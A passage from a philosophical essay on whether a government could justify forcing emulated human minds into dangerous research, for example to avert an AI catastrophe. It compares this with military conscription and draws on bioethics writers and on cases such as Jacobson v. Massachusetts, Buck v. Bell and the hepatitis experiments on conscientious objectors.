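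This is a good answer to the claim that payment always ends a duty. But the other beachgoers need not attempt a rescue while the lifeguard is at his post. Chan and Harris accept that paying taxes might be enough if the money also attracted all the subjects that research needed. So, as with an army, fairness would justify compulsion only if too few paid volunteers came forward.

Brassington also doubted that a shirker wrongs a housemate who would have cleaned the kitchen anyway. Chan and Harris answer that, by this reasoning, the shirker could also stop paying his half of the rent, because the housemate would cover it to avoid eviction.

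Chan and Harris reply less convincingly to Brassington's objection that there are other, possibly more urgent, ways to save people, such as paying for food or health care. They agree that a volunteer on his way to a laboratory should stop to save a drowning child, but they see no reason why he shouldn't go to the laboratory the next day. That is true if the experiment takes an afternoon, but if it killed an emulated subject or left its mind damaged, the subject might never be able to help anyone else.

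Other writers treat taking part in research as a contribution to a public good. The American bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes argued in 2005 that reasonable people should support policies making participation a social duty. In a 2009 article, Owen Schaefer, Ezekiel Emanuel and Alan Wertheimer pointed out that anyone can benefit from medical knowledge without having contributed to it. They wanted to reverse the usual presumption, so that people would take part unless they had a good reason not to.

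Research that averted an AI catastrophe would be a public good too, since nobody could be excluded from the benefit. But a serious risk of death or lasting injury is a good reason to decline, so this presumption in favor of taking part would not justify putting an unwilling subject into a dangerous experiment.

Philosophers disagree about whether people have a duty to take part in research even when the burden is very small. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* (2016) argues that people have some duty to let researchers study their health records, because doing so is an easy way to help others. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (2020) replies that the loss of privacy, the risk of stigma and the damage to trust are real harms, and that people should decide for themselves whether to accept them. If it is unclear whether people must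 share their health records, everyday duties to support research are unlikely to require an emulation to let scientists rewrite its memory, and a case for compelling it to do so would have to depend on an emergency.

### Wertheimer on compulsion

People may have a duty that the state should not enforce, such as a duty to keep a promise to a friend. Wertheimer, a political philosopher, addressed enforcement in a 2014 article, "(Why) Should We Require Consent to Participation in Research?" He argued that the principles people usually cite for requiring consent do not rule out compulsory participation. These include respect for autonomy and bodily integrity, and the principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means.

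States already compel people to do many things, which is a problem for these principles. A juror may lose a week to a trial that doesn't interest him, and a conscript may spend a year unable to choose where he sleeps. Someone who accepts these duties can't object to a compulsory one-hour interview just because the subject would rather be elsewhere.

Bodily integrity is also a weaker reason than it seems for allowing compelled military service but not compelled research participation. Many studies can be done without touching anyone, and some governments require vaccinations, which do involve the body. It would also be odd for a government to refuse to take a man's blood sample out of respect for his body, yet send him where other people will shoot at him.

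The principle against treating people merely as means raises a similar problem. A juror serves other people's ends, but few of us think that the court treats him merely as a means. If a compulsory experiment does treat its subject that way, it must be for some reason beyond the fact that he serves others. Perhaps the burden is too heavy or the wrong people bear it, but an experiment could avoid both faults.

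Wertheimer concluded that compelling people to take part in research could be legitimate as a matter of basic moral principle, but he still favored a general ban. His reasons were "second-order" ones, about which rules a society should adopt. For example, a police officer might occasionally be right to search a house without a warrant, but a society may still do better to forbid such searches, because officers will often misjudge when they are right. Similarly, researchers tend to overrate their own projects, and patients who feared compulsion might avoid hospitals.

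A ban of this kind would probably be even more useful for emulations, since experiments on a secret copy might leave no patient, relative or body to reveal the abuse. A defender of compulsion could still propose an emergency exception with independent inspectors and argue that Wertheimer's reasons no longer applied. Webster's warning about a government that judges its own needs would apply to such an exception. But Wertheimer's position does not rule it out, because it does not imply that altering an unwilling emulation's mind is always wrong.

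Barnhill (2015), in *The most plausible pro-coercion view*, proposes a milder form of compulsion, which would penalize people for not taking part in research but still require their informed consent. A government might fine those who refused, but researchers could not experiment on them without their consent. This incentive-based enforcement leaves people a real choice to refuse. It resembles a draft that sends a man to prison for refusing to serve but does not take him to the front by force.

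Agreement under threat may not be worth much. *Payment in challenge studies* describes Wertheimer's own test of coercion. A proposal is coercive if it threatens to leave someone worse off than he would otherwise be and he has no reasonable alternative to accepting it. By this test, threatening ten years in prison for refusal would be coercive, but threatening a $50 fine probably would not, because paying the fine is a reasonable alternative.

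Few people would risk brain damage to save $50, so a penalty that drew enough subjects into dangerous research would probably be coercive. Barnhill's approach is therefore most promising for studies safe enough to need little compulsion. An emulation that would be deleted for refusing would have no reasonable alternative to taking part.

### Jonas on why an experiment differs from a battle

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas had taken a much stricter view in "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects" (1969). According to Palmieri's *Treating the Body as a Thing*, the anesthesiologist Henry Beecher had drawn attention in 1966 to 22 American cases in which researchers harmed people who did not understand the risks or did not know they were in an experiment. Two years later, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences invited Jonas to speak about the ethics of such research.

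Jonas's main objection was that researchers make a subject "a passive thing merely to be acted on." The subject's body supplies a sample, and his own purposes have no part in the work. Jonas thought this was more serious than using the subject as a means, which he said "happens in social contexts of all kinds."

Jonas contrasted this with conscription. Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, explained the contrast at the council's *Sixth Meeting* (2002). A conscripted soldier follows orders and serves other people's ends, but he still acts, and he understands what he is doing. The contrast directly challenges the fifth premise of the argument from precedent, that being a research subject is relevantly like serving as a soldier.

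The contrast seems right for many experiments, but not all. A soldier under shelling may spend days just waiting, while a subject who solves problems and describes how each change feels is doing skilled work. Jonas's objection would therefore be strongest when researchers paused, edited or deleted an emulation, and weaker when they watched it work. Acting is also not obviously better for the conscript, since the army may want him to kill people.

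### Progress and disaster

Jonas thought society could plainly do without human experiments, though some of his contemporaries said it could not. As long as people die of heart disease and cancer at the usual rate, he wrote, society "can go on flourishing in every way." He called medical progress "an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment." He thought we would wrong our descendants by leaving them a plundered planet, but not by failing to cure arthritis. On this view, the social contract does not entitle citizens to force one another into experiments for the sake of progress.

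Jonas also rejected the idea that patients owe society their bodies in return for earlier discoveries. According to Queensborough Community College's *Human Experimentation*, he held that society is in debt to the "martyrs" of past research, so it has no right to demand more sacrifices. This objection counts against a duty to repay the past, but Harris can avoid it because he and Chan base their fairness argument on sustaining an institution that people still benefit from. They deny that people must support everything that made their existence possible.

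Jonas thought that averting a disaster always carries more weight than promoting a good. The Washington Examiner's *Stem Cells and Torture* (2009) quotes his examples of things a society cannot allow, which include an epidemic like the Black Death and malaria that weakens a whole population. These might justify "extraordinary remedies," perhaps including experiments that would otherwise be forbidden. He gave the same priority to averting disasters further in the future, but held that less urgent dangers justify less sweeping measures.

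Jonas therefore offers only limited support to someone who opposes all compulsory research on emulations. Human extinction would be worse than the Black Death. If it were close and experiments could prevent it, Jonas's reasons for calling medical progress optional would not apply. If it were decades away, or the experiments were unlikely to work, he would allow much less.

Jonas would still have resisted the argument from precedent. He thought that a nation at war suspends protections that individuals normally have, and makes some of them carry a far greater risk than others, in a way that ordinary ethics can hardly justify. He therefore did not regard wartime conscription as an ordinary power of government that could be put to new uses. A captain may throw the cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm, but this doesn't give him a general power over cargo. In the same way, a government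 that had rightly drafted soldiers would still have to show that the danger from AI was itself an emergency.

London (2003), in *Threats to the Common Good*, finds a weakness in this position while discussing research on defenses against biological weapons. Jonas assumed, for the sake of argument, that society has a good separate from the good of its members. That assumption protects people when society is safe, because most diseases threaten only individuals. But when something threatens society as a whole, almost the only limit on the response is that it must not destroy society too. A government could sacrifice a great many people within that limit. It might even have a reason to hide the sacrifice, since the public might otherwise turn against the government.

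London prefers to define the common good as the basic interests that all members of a community share, such as developing their abilities, forming relationships and controlling what happens to them. Disease threatens these interests, but so does a government that forces people into research. London would therefore require consent even in an emergency. He would also limit the risks that volunteers could accept, perhaps to those that police officers and firefighters regularly face.

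If emulations were members of the community, this would rule out compelling them to take part, as well as some experiments they might volunteer for. The limit on risk seems too low for an emergency in which everyone might die. Volunteers have accepted greater risks when less was at stake, and extinction would end everyone's control over their own lives. But London is right that an emergency should not remove every limit at once. If a government may do whatever prevents a catastrophe, it needs to say what it would still refuse to do to an emulated subject, and Jonas gives it little help in deciding that.

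### Who should take the risk

Jonas thought an experiment turned its subject into a thing unless the subject shared the purpose of the research and wanted it to succeed, so consent alone was not enough. He concluded that researchers should recruit themselves first, then people who were well educated, highly motivated and free to refuse, and should be slowest to use the sick and the captive. He regarded even a call for volunteers as partly conscription, because people feel pressure to please the physicians they depend on.

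Some scientists have met Jonas's ideal. Paul McHugh, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins, gave the President's Council on Bioethics two examples from his own hospital. Jesse Lazear, a young physician, died as a subject in Walter Reed's research on yellow fever. The surgeon William Halsted tested cocaine as a local anesthetic on himself and his colleagues. The work helped create modern dental anesthesia, but Halsted became addicted, as did some of his friends, several of whom died.

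Halsted's case suggests a problem with the rule, since people who care deeply about a project may accept risks they ought to refuse. Fethe, in *Beyond voluntary consent*, defends Jonas's view that nobody has a duty to volunteer except in a widespread medical emergency. But he argues that favoring people who identify with the project adds little to ordinary informed consent and may weaken it. A committed scientist might find it harder to withdraw than a stranger would.

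The rule could also exclude people with good reasons of their own to take part. Janet Rowley, a geneticist on the council, said that cancer patients who have tried every standard treatment often ask for experimental ones, and that the successful treatment of childhood leukemia depended on such patients. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that early cancer trials directly help only about 4 to 6 percent of their subjects, often just by shrinking a tumor, and that many participants expect more.

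The theologian Gilbert Meilaender told the council that Jonas wanted to stop researchers from using someone merely because he was convenient, and added that "nobody is handier than the desperate man." An emulation already running on the laboratory's computer would be even more convenient. Jonas's rule would require the scientists who wanted the experiments to offer their own brains for scanning first. A program that conscripted emulations would reverse that order by starting with those least able to leave.

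Jonas also insisted that researchers must never use an unconscious patient, because "utter helplessness demands utter protection." A paused emulation would be just as helpless. Under this rule, researchers could not pause an unwilling subject, alter its mind and restart it, even if it would never notice the change, unless an emergency suspended this rule too.

### Taking a kidney and altering a mind

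Cécile Fabre doubts that a state may force unwilling recruits into combat units, but she thinks it may sometimes compel people to give up a kidney. She makes the case in *Whose Body Is It Anyway?* (2006), which also defends compulsory civilian service. *Is the Body Special?* (Eyal 2009) sets out her reasoning. Many people think the poor have a claim to some of other people's money if they need it to lead a minimally flourishing life. Fabre sees no reason why the sick should not have a similar claim to other people's help. She argues that if the state may make a healthy person work for the sick, it may also take a body part they need, provided that he can still lead a minimally flourishing life without it.

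The comparison with military service makes her view harder to dismiss. According to Eyal, a properly performed kidney removal carries a 0.03 percent risk of death, and people can function normally with one kidney. If a government took one kidney from each of 10,000 people, about three would die. A wartime draft of 10,000 people could easily kill hundreds. Many people who accept the draft would still find the kidney program monstrous, and the size of the risk cannot explain why they judge the two differently.

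Eyal's explanation is that people care how deeply others intrude on them. They mind a stranger entering their apartment, mind it more if he enters the bedroom, and mind it most if he enters their body. They usually see intrusion into the body as "utterly disrespectful." Eyal argues that this view matters even if it is mistaken. If almost everyone sees the forced taking of organs as humiliating, and nothing will change their minds, a policy of taking organs by force will make it harder for its victims to respect themselves.

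*Against Body Exceptionalism* (Fabre 2009) identifies this as Eyal's central objection and still rejects the view that justice can require us to give up money but never body parts. Her defenders could reasonably answer Eyal that conscription also humiliates people, with shaved heads and shouted orders, yet countries honor those who go through it. If everyone faced the same kidney lottery and society treated donors like veterans, losing a kidney might come to seem honorable. But Eyal's objection would stand if people still felt humiliated. Martin Wilkinson suggests that if Fabre's principles do permit taking organs, we might conclude "so much the worse for her principles."

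Altering an emulated mind is a greater intrusion than removing a kidney, because a kidney donor remains the same person with the same convictions. If people object more strongly to deeper intrusions, they should object most strongly to a change in how they think. Some emulations might mind small edits no more than other people mind a cup of coffee. Eyal's argument depends on what the subjects find humiliating, so it would then give less reason to forbid those edits.

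Fabre's principle would give emulated subjects some protection, because it does not let the state take anything a person needs for a minimally flourishing life. It might allow an experiment that slightly worsened a subject's memory for a week, but not one that left the subject in lasting distress. Her argument therefore does not support the most dangerous research on emulations, even though it goes further than most people would in letting the state use someone's body. A defender of that research would have to appeal to an emergency instead. Eyal notes that even libertarians, who otherwise forbid the state to take any part of a person without consent, tend to set aside "looming catastrophes."

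Drafting a soldier also differs from altering a mind in whether the person still decides, however deep the intrusion feels. The Washington Examiner essay discusses the German theologian Helmut Thielicke, who distinguished coercing a person from bypassing his power to decide. Threats are meant to force a decision, so a man who must choose between the army and prison is coerced but still chooses. Thielicke thought torture and truth drugs were meant to get a result without any decision from the person, and he condemned both for that reason, although a truth drug need not hurt.

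If the government fined an emulation for refusing to take part in research, and the emulation then let researchers change its eyesight, the case would resemble the draft. But if the researchers edited its mind until it agreed, they would be using outcome enforcement, which brings about the required result whatever the person chooses. Barnhill's requirement of informed agreement would then protect nobody, because the researchers could produce the agreement themselves.

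## How governments have used the draft to justify other demands on the body

Jonas saw wartime conscription as an exception to ordinary ethics and did not want it to become a model for other policies. American judges have used it as one at least twice. In 1905 the Supreme Court cited the draft in upholding compulsory vaccination, and in 1927 it used soldiers' deaths to justify forced sterilization. Armies have also had many opportunities to use draftees as research subjects, but they have rarely claimed a right to do so.

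### Compulsory vaccination

In February 1902, with smallpox spreading, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered all residents to get vaccinated unless they had been successfully vaccinated in the previous five years. Vaccination was free, and adults who refused had to pay five dollars. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, saying that a childhood vaccination had made him ill for a long time and that his son had reacted badly too. He also argued that every free person has a right to care for his own body as he thinks best.

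In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a fine for refusing smallpox vaccination, with two justices dissenting. Writing for the majority, Justice John Marshall Harlan noted that the state already controlled people's bodies in other ways. Officials could quarantine a healthy traveler who arrived on a ship where others had had yellow fever, he wrote, and the government could force a man into the army, whatever his religious or political convictions, to "risk the chance of being shot down in its defense." Harlan concluded that the public may sometimes protect itself without the consent of the person whose body is involved.

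Harlan used the draft carefully, as a counterexample. Jacobson claimed a nearly absolute right, and a single accepted counterexample is enough to refute an absolute claim. Harlan did not argue that the state may vaccinate people because it may draft them. His example does assume that the draft is legitimate, which the Court did not rule on until the *Selective Draft Law Cases* of 1918. But someone who rejects conscription would still have to explain why the state may quarantine the traveler in Harlan's other example.

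Harlan defended vaccination itself on other grounds. Smallpox was already in the city, and most doctors had supported vaccination for nearly a century and thought its risks were very small. A footnote cites an epidemic in the German town of Chemnitz in 1870 and 1871, in which fewer than 2 percent of vaccinated residents caught smallpox, compared with 46 percent of the unvaccinated. Harlan added that courts could intervene if officials acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what public safety required. Vaccinating an adult whose health made it dangerous, he wrote, would be "cruel and inhuman in the last degree."

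These reasons give little support to dangerous experiments on emulated subjects. Researchers carry out experiments because they don't yet know what will happen, so they could not appeal to a century of experience. A vaccine also protects the person who receives it, while a research subject may not benefit at all. And Massachusetts let Jacobson remain unvaccinated if he paid a five-dollar fine. His lawyer told the Court that no state vaccinated people by force.

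*Jacobson* is still good law, and courts have extended it. UNLV School of Law's *Chapter 7.B.1*, an update to a health-law casebook, reports that in 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states applied *Jacobson* even to a vaccine that only makes a disease milder, as long as officials could reasonably conclude that it protects public health. One dissenter warned that this gave the government something close to "carte blanche" over medical treatment. The warning has some merit, because Harlan had relied on a community's right of self-defense, and a vaccine that does not stop transmission mainly protects the person who takes it. Bloomberg Law's *Justices Deny Review of Los Angeles Schools’ Vaccine Mandate* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court left the ruling in place in May.

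Religious objectors have also had little success. In *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), the Second Circuit cited *Jacobson* in rejecting a challenge from three Amish schools that New York had fined a total of $118,000 for admitting children without proof of vaccination. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that in December the Court refused a Maine father's request to exempt his son from school vaccines, though two justices would have granted it. The legislatures of Idaho and Florida, however, now prohibit vaccine mandates.

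### Forced sterilization

A Virginia law of 1924 allowed the superintendents of certain state institutions to have an inmate sterilized if they judged that the inmate had a hereditary form of insanity or "imbecility." The first test of the law involved Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old at the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*, the colony's superintendent arranged for an appeal against his own order because he wanted the courts to approve the law before he used it widely.

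The U.S. Supreme Court's *Buck v. Bell* (1927) approved compulsory sterilization, with one justice dissenting. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had been wounded three times in the Civil War and was on the Court when it upheld compulsory vaccination in *Jacobson*, wrote the opinion. He argued that because "the public welfare may call upon the best citizens for their lives," the state could also demand "lesser sacrifices" from people he considered already a drain on it. He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes."

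Holmes assumed that a power to impose a great burden includes the power to impose any smaller one. But a court may imprison a murderer for life only because of his crime, and that power doesn't let it imprison an innocent man for even a day. Similarly, a state may send soldiers to their deaths, if it may do so at all, because an enemy threatens the community and soldiers can stop it. Virginia faced no comparable threat. Holmes's fear that the country would be "swamped with incompetence" rested on bad science and, in Buck's case, on false evidence. Historians later found that Buck had done well enough at school and had become pregnant because of a rape. Her daughter, whom Holmes counted as the third generation of "imbeciles," made her school's honor roll.

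Holmes also misused *Jacobson*. Harlan had cited the draft to show that the right to control one's own body has exceptions, and had then given separate reasons for requiring vaccination. Holmes treated the exception as a general principle. He also ignored the fact that Jacobson could refuse and pay a fine, while Buck would be sterilized whatever she decided.

Governments justify a wartime draft as a burden shared among citizens who all need protection, but Virginia's sterilization law applied only to people in institutions, whom Justice Holmes contrasted with the "best citizens." He dismissed the complaint about unequal treatment as "the usual last resort of constitutional arguments," and replied that a law may begin with the people it can reach and extend to others later. A government could use the same argument to conscript emulations already running on its computers first, and promise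 to include biological people when scanning became safer.

Holmes's reasoning would be easy to apply to emulated subjects, because almost anything a state might do to a person is a smaller sacrifice than their life. A month of painful experiments is a smaller sacrifice, and deleting an emulation that has a recent backup may be too. If the state only had to show that it was asking for less than it asks of soldiers, it could justify nearly any experiment, so it also needs to show that the reason for drafting soldiers applies to the experiment.

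The comparison with soldiers probably did not cause many sterilizations by itself. Indiana had already passed a sterilization law in 1907, and eugenicists had many other arguments. But Harris (2020), in *Why Buck v. Bell Still Matters*, writes that the decision revived a eugenics movement that had been fading. Harris puts the number of people forcibly sterilized in the United States in the twentieth century at more than 70,000, most of them women of color. Nazi defendants at Nuremberg cited the case in their defense.

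The Supreme Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*, although in 1942 it struck down an Oklahoma law that provided for sterilizing some repeat thieves but not embezzlers. Virginia repealed its sterilization law in 1974 and apologized to the victims in 2002. According to Origins' *The Sterilization of Carrie Buck*, only Virginia, North Carolina and California have authorized payments to survivors. *Buck v. Bell in the Aftermath of Dobbs v. Jackson* (2025) argues that the decision fails the tests the Court now applies to its precedents and that the justices should overturn it.

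### Conscientious objectors as research subjects

The United States came closest to combining conscription with research during the Second World War. A drafted man who objected to fighting could take a noncombatant job in the army. If he objected to that too, he could go to a Civilian Public Service camp and do unpaid work "of national importance." Men who refused both went to prison. More than a thousand men in the camps became subjects in medical experiments.

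Their best-known experiment took place at the University of Minnesota, where the physiologist Ancel Keys wanted to learn how to feed the starving people of Europe after the war. He chose 36 men from more than 200 volunteers. From November 1944 the men ate normally for twelve weeks while his staff measured them. For the next twenty-four weeks they got roughly half as much food, mostly potatoes, turnips, bread and macaroni, and had to walk 22 miles a week. Keys then compared ways of recovering by dividing the men into groups and giving each group a different amount of food.

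The men lost about a quarter of their body weight. They became weak, cold and depressed, and thought constantly about food. During the recovery period, one chopped off three of his fingers with an axe and later said he wasn't sure whether he had meant to. Yet many of the survivors told interviewers around sixty years later that they would do it again.

Other objectors let researchers infect them with hepatitis. *Gallows Humor, Sacred Conscience* (Schmitz, 2026) retells this history from the work of the sociologist Sydney Halpern. The research began because of another form of compulsion, the army's 1942 requirement that all service members take a yellow fever vaccine. The vaccine turned out to contain the hepatitis virus, which infected an estimated 300,000 people and put more than 50,000 in the hospital. Officials needed subjects to study the disease, and they found objectors more convenient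 than soldiers or the general public because they worried that experiments on those groups would spread the disease and bring bad publicity.

The historic peace churches (the Quakers, Mennonites and Brethren) had lobbied for the camps and spent more than $7 million on them, and they were the first to propose using objectors in medical research. Many of the men were eager to help. Timothy Haworth wrote on his draft form that he was willing to die in serving his country but not to kill for it. Experiments let such men share the danger of the war without violating their beliefs.

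Nobody coerced the men into the experiments by Wertheimer's test, because a man who declined stayed in his camp. But that test compares an offer with the situation a person would otherwise be in, and the government had used the draft to put these men in the camps. A landlord who turns off the heating and then offers his tenant a warm room in return for a favor leaves the tenant free to say no, but gives himself an unfair advantage. The government had a better reason for drafting men than the landlord has for turning off the heat, but confining people to dull, unpaid work still makes them easier to recruit. An emulation choosing between an experiment and years of isolation would be in a similar but worse position.

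The hepatitis researchers also withheld information. Their recruiting flyers put the risk of death at about one in a thousand but left out the risk of long-term disability. Stanhope Bayne-Jones, a senior official in the Army Surgeon General's office, knew that the government would not compensate objectors who were disabled. When two men were still sick at the end of an experiment, the lead researcher asked for medical discharges and continuing care. Bayne-Jones refused and referred him to the waivers the men had signed. Schmitz concludes that the experiments were permissible in principle, but that the researchers violated the men's dignity by withholding this information.

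The men's willingness was also useful for publicity. Bayne-Jones reviewed newspaper articles before publication and encouraged stories about patriotic volunteers. Newspapers also presented the prisoners in the program as heroic volunteers, but researchers kept their experiments on mentally impaired people largely hidden from the public. Some of the prisoners and mental patients became severely ill or died. The number of subjects tripled between 1946 and 1954, and all the new subjects, including disabled children, lived in closed institutions. By the time the program ended in 1972, researchers had infected more than 3,700 people.

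The objectors' example shows that people who refuse to fight may accept serious risks as research subjects, so a government should ask for volunteers before it considers compulsion. But it also shows that researchers can use real volunteers to make a program look better than it is. A laboratory could publicize a few enthusiastic emulations while running experiments on copies that never agreed to take part.

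### Untested drugs in the Gulf War

In 1990, as American troops prepared to fight Iraq, the Pentagon feared chemical and biological attacks. It wanted to give the troops pyridostigmine bromide, a pill meant to make the treatment for nerve gas more effective, and a vaccine against botulinum toxin. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved either for this purpose, so the military would normally have needed each person's informed consent. That December the FDA issued a rule allowing its commissioner to waive consent when getting it was "not feasible" in combat, and it soon granted waivers for both.

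An anonymous serviceman sued in January 1991. A federal judge dismissed the case, *Doe v. Sullivan*, reasoning in part that courts should not second-guess military decisions and that the Pentagon meant to protect its troops, not to experiment on them. An appeals court upheld the rule in July, after the war had ended. About 250,000 troops took the pills. Commanders decided to make the vaccine voluntary, and about 8,000 people received it.

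The FDA later found that the military had not kept proper records or given troops the information it had promised. A federal advisory committee concluded in 2008 that the pills had contributed to the chronic illness many veterans have, though other reviewers have found the evidence too weak to tell whether they did.

In 1998 Congress tightened the rules so that only the president may waive consent, and only for a particular military operation, after stating in writing that asking for consent would not be in the interests of national security. In 2003 a federal judge relied on this law to stop compulsory anthrax vaccinations, finding that the FDA had not approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax and that the president had signed no waiver. A separate law forbids the Pentagon to pay for research on people who have not consented, with exceptions only for research that may benefit the subjects.

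The waiver is a poor precedent for compulsory research participation, although it is often described as permission to experiment on soldiers. The troops of 1991 had enlisted, and the government defended the drugs as protection for the people taking them. It never claimed that it could endanger a soldier to learn something useful to others. The greater worry is that a government could avoid the rules for research by calling an experiment something else. Someone who wanted to make an untested change to an emulated subject's mind could describe it as a repair or a safety update.

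### Israeli conscripts

Israel is a better test of whether a duty to fight includes taking part in medical research, because it drafts most of its young people and regards the army as essential to its survival. The army's medical corps runs experiments whose subjects are mostly conscripts, but it asks for their consent, and the debate has been about whether a conscript can really give it.

In 2008 a group of former soldiers sued the Ministry of Defense over an experiment in the 1970s that they believed had damaged their health, though they had no compelling medical evidence that it had. The state at first refused to settle, because several thousand others had taken part in similar experiments and might also claim compensation. The court asked the philosopher Asa Kasher for an opinion on the ethics of the case, and the two sides then reached an agreement.

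Kasher (2017), in *Soldiers as subjects of medical research*, argues that conscripts may take part in experiments under stricter conditions than usual, but not during their first months of service. New recruits are learning to obey in nearly every part of their lives and do not yet understand how much of their freedom as citizens they keep. Israeli rules allow some experiments on them. Kasher thinks the army should reconsider this, because researchers could usually study civilians of the same age or soldiers who have served for about six months instead.

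Kasher also finds a conflict in the commander's role. Commanders are responsible for their soldiers' lives, so they can't ignore an experiment on their own unit, but if they get involved, their soldiers may feel pressure to take part. He knows of no established practice for resolving this. He would require the army to investigate and treat any later illness that an experiment probably caused, and to give former subjects access to an independent physician.

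Kasher's argument about new recruits would apply strongly to an emulation that had just started running in a laboratory, though he does not write about emulations. The emulation might depend on the researchers for everything, including information about its right to refuse. Six months in the same laboratory might not make it much less dependent, because it might not be able to talk to family or go home on leave as a conscript can.

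### What the human rights covenant allows

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that the United Nations adopted in 1966 and more than 170 countries have joined, deals with both conscription and experiments. Article 8 forbids slavery, servitude and forced labor, but it does not count military service as forced labor, or the civilian service that some countries require of conscientious objectors. It also exempts work that a government demands in an emergency or calamity that threatens the community's life or well-being.

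Article 7 forbids torture, cruel treatment, and medical or scientific experiments on anyone who has not freely consented. Article 4 lets a government suspend some of its obligations during a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation," but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. The government may then suspend the ban on forced labor, but never article 7.

A country fighting for its survival may therefore draft a man without breaking the ban on forced labor. If he objects to fighting, it may require him to plant trees or work in a hospital. But it may not infect him with hepatitis against his will, even if the experiment would save more soldiers than he could by fighting.

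*Surrogate consent to non-beneficial research* suggests that the right not to be experimented on might sometimes have to give way to other people's right to health. That may be true morally, but the treaty contains no such exception. Its drafters wrote it after the Nazi experiments, which some of the doctors responsible had defended as necessary in wartime, so they had good reason not to let governments decide in an emergency.

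The treaty counts against the fifth premise of the argument from precedent, that being a research subject is relevantly like serving as a soldier. The states negotiating it considered both kinds of compulsion, and they kept their power to draft people while giving up any power to force them into experiments. This does not prove that conscription is just, because many of those states had drafts and probably would not have agreed to give them up. The treaty also does not explain why experiments are worse than battle.

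If emulations counted as people under the treaty, its exception for calamities might let a government make emulated researchers work on preventing an AI catastrophe, but it would not let the government make them research subjects. In practice, it would be hard to separate the work from experimentation, because a government might order an emulated researcher to work at a thousand times human speed before anyone knew what that would do to its mind.

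## Whether an emulation would owe the community anything

A conscript has usually attended the schools of the country that drafts him and been protected by its police and army, and in a democracy he can vote against the government that calls him up. The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that emulated subjects have the same relationship to the community. Writers on conscription have not discussed emulations, so their arguments apply to this premise only by extension.

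### Citizenship and the vote

If people owe military service under a social contract, an emulation would have to be a party to that contract before it owed anything. Bradley and Saad describe what life might be like for an emulation outside the contract. They list ten ways a company could wrong an AI system while trying to make it safe, and illustrate them with Emma, an imaginary emulation with the abilities of an ordinary adult. One is disenfranchisement. Emma lives under laws and economic rules like everyone else, but she cannot vote, own property or make a contract, and the company keeps her from forming political opinions in case they annoy its customers. Appointing an officer to defend her interests would not be enough, because other institutions make many of the rules that affect her.

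The social contract argument does not apply to Emma, because Hobbes tied obligation to protection and her government gives her none. A state that wanted to use the argument would first have to give emulations citizenship, with access to the courts and some protection against the people who own their hardware.

A community that conscripted emulated people would probably have to give them the vote too. In 1942 the United States lowered its draft age to 18, while nearly every state still required voters to be 21. Campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and in 1971, during the Vietnam War, the Twenty-sixth Amendment lowered the voting age to 18.

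The argument that people who can be drafted should be able to vote is stronger as a claim about fairness than as one about competence, because a good soldier may have poor political judgment. People whom the government may send to their deaths should have a say in whether it sends them, and this applies equally to emulated people. But the argument does not show that a government may draft anyone who can vote. American women have voted nationally since 1920, and the country has never drafted them. Giving emulations the vote would therefore remove one objection to conscripting them without supplying a reason to do it.

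The vote might not protect them much either. Eighteen-year-olds had parents and older friends who voted, but a few hundred emulations could lose every vote on whether to experiment on them. Forrester reports that Rawls, when he still defended fair play as the basis of political obligation, allowed that a minority oppressed by a permanent majority "may no longer be obligated by a duty of fair play." Emulations outvoted in this way would have a good claim to the same exemption.

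If emulations became numerous and could vote, anybody with enough hardware could create a million voters the night before an election. A government might respond by giving all the copies of one scanned person a single vote to share. But a government that counted a thousand copies as one voter could hardly justify counting them as a thousand people when it needed research subjects.

An emulation's decision to stay in a country could be better evidence of consent than a biological citizen's. Klosko points out in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* (1991) that staying is weak evidence of consent partly because leaving can mean giving up a career, home and family. An emulation might be able to emigrate by transferring its file to another country. Chomanski suggests letting emulations choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete to treat them well in return for their taxes.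 An emulation that stayed under this system would have agreed to its government's rules more clearly than most people do. But a country that drafted emulations for dangerous experiments would soon have none left unless it stopped them from leaving, and then their staying would not be evidence of consent.

### Whether an emulation inherits debts

A defender of compulsion might object that an emulation is not a newcomer, because it remembers growing up in the country. If the scanned person benefited from forty years of schools, roads and national defense, perhaps the emulation owes something for them under the fair-play principle.

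Whether an emulation would owe the community anything depends partly on whether it is the same person as the one who was scanned, which is disputed. If it is, it should inherit that person's house, savings and citizenship as well as any debts, and a government could not claim the debts while refusing to recognize the rest. The emulation might also owe little. Scanning now requires a dead brain, so many early emulations could be copies of people who died old. A woman who died at 80 after paying taxes for fifty years was well past draft age and had already met her obligations to the state, so her emulation would not inherit any that were unmet.

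Now suppose that the emulation is a new person. Children don't owe the state for their parents' schooling, even though they benefit from it. An emulation benefits more than a child does, since an emulated surgeon would have the skills that taxpayers paid for. But fair play concerns schemes that someone still benefits from, so any debt should depend on what the community does for the emulation now. If it lives freely, with police guarding its servers and courts enforcing its contracts, it benefits much as other residents do and should bear a similar share of the burdens. An emulation confined to a laboratory gets electricity and repairs, but the laboratory provides them for its own purposes, so the emulation doesn't seem to owe anything in return.

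Copying makes the idea of an inherited debt harder to defend. If the scanned person died owing one year of service, and a laboratory made a thousand copies who each owed the whole debt, the state could collect a thousand years of service in return for one person's schooling. It could also increase the total whenever it liked by making more copies. Creditors cannot normally multiply a debt this way. When several people sign for one loan, the bank may be able to collect from any of them, but it can collect the debt only once.

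The thousand copies could divide the year equally, so that each would owe about nine hours, which might cover an afternoon of memory tests. They could not divide a fatal experiment, so they would have to draw lots, and after one had served, the others would owe nothing on the scanned person's account. Each copy could still acquire obligations of its own. If all thousand lived freely for ten years under the state's protection, each would owe as much as any other resident, but a copy made this morning would have had no time to benefit.

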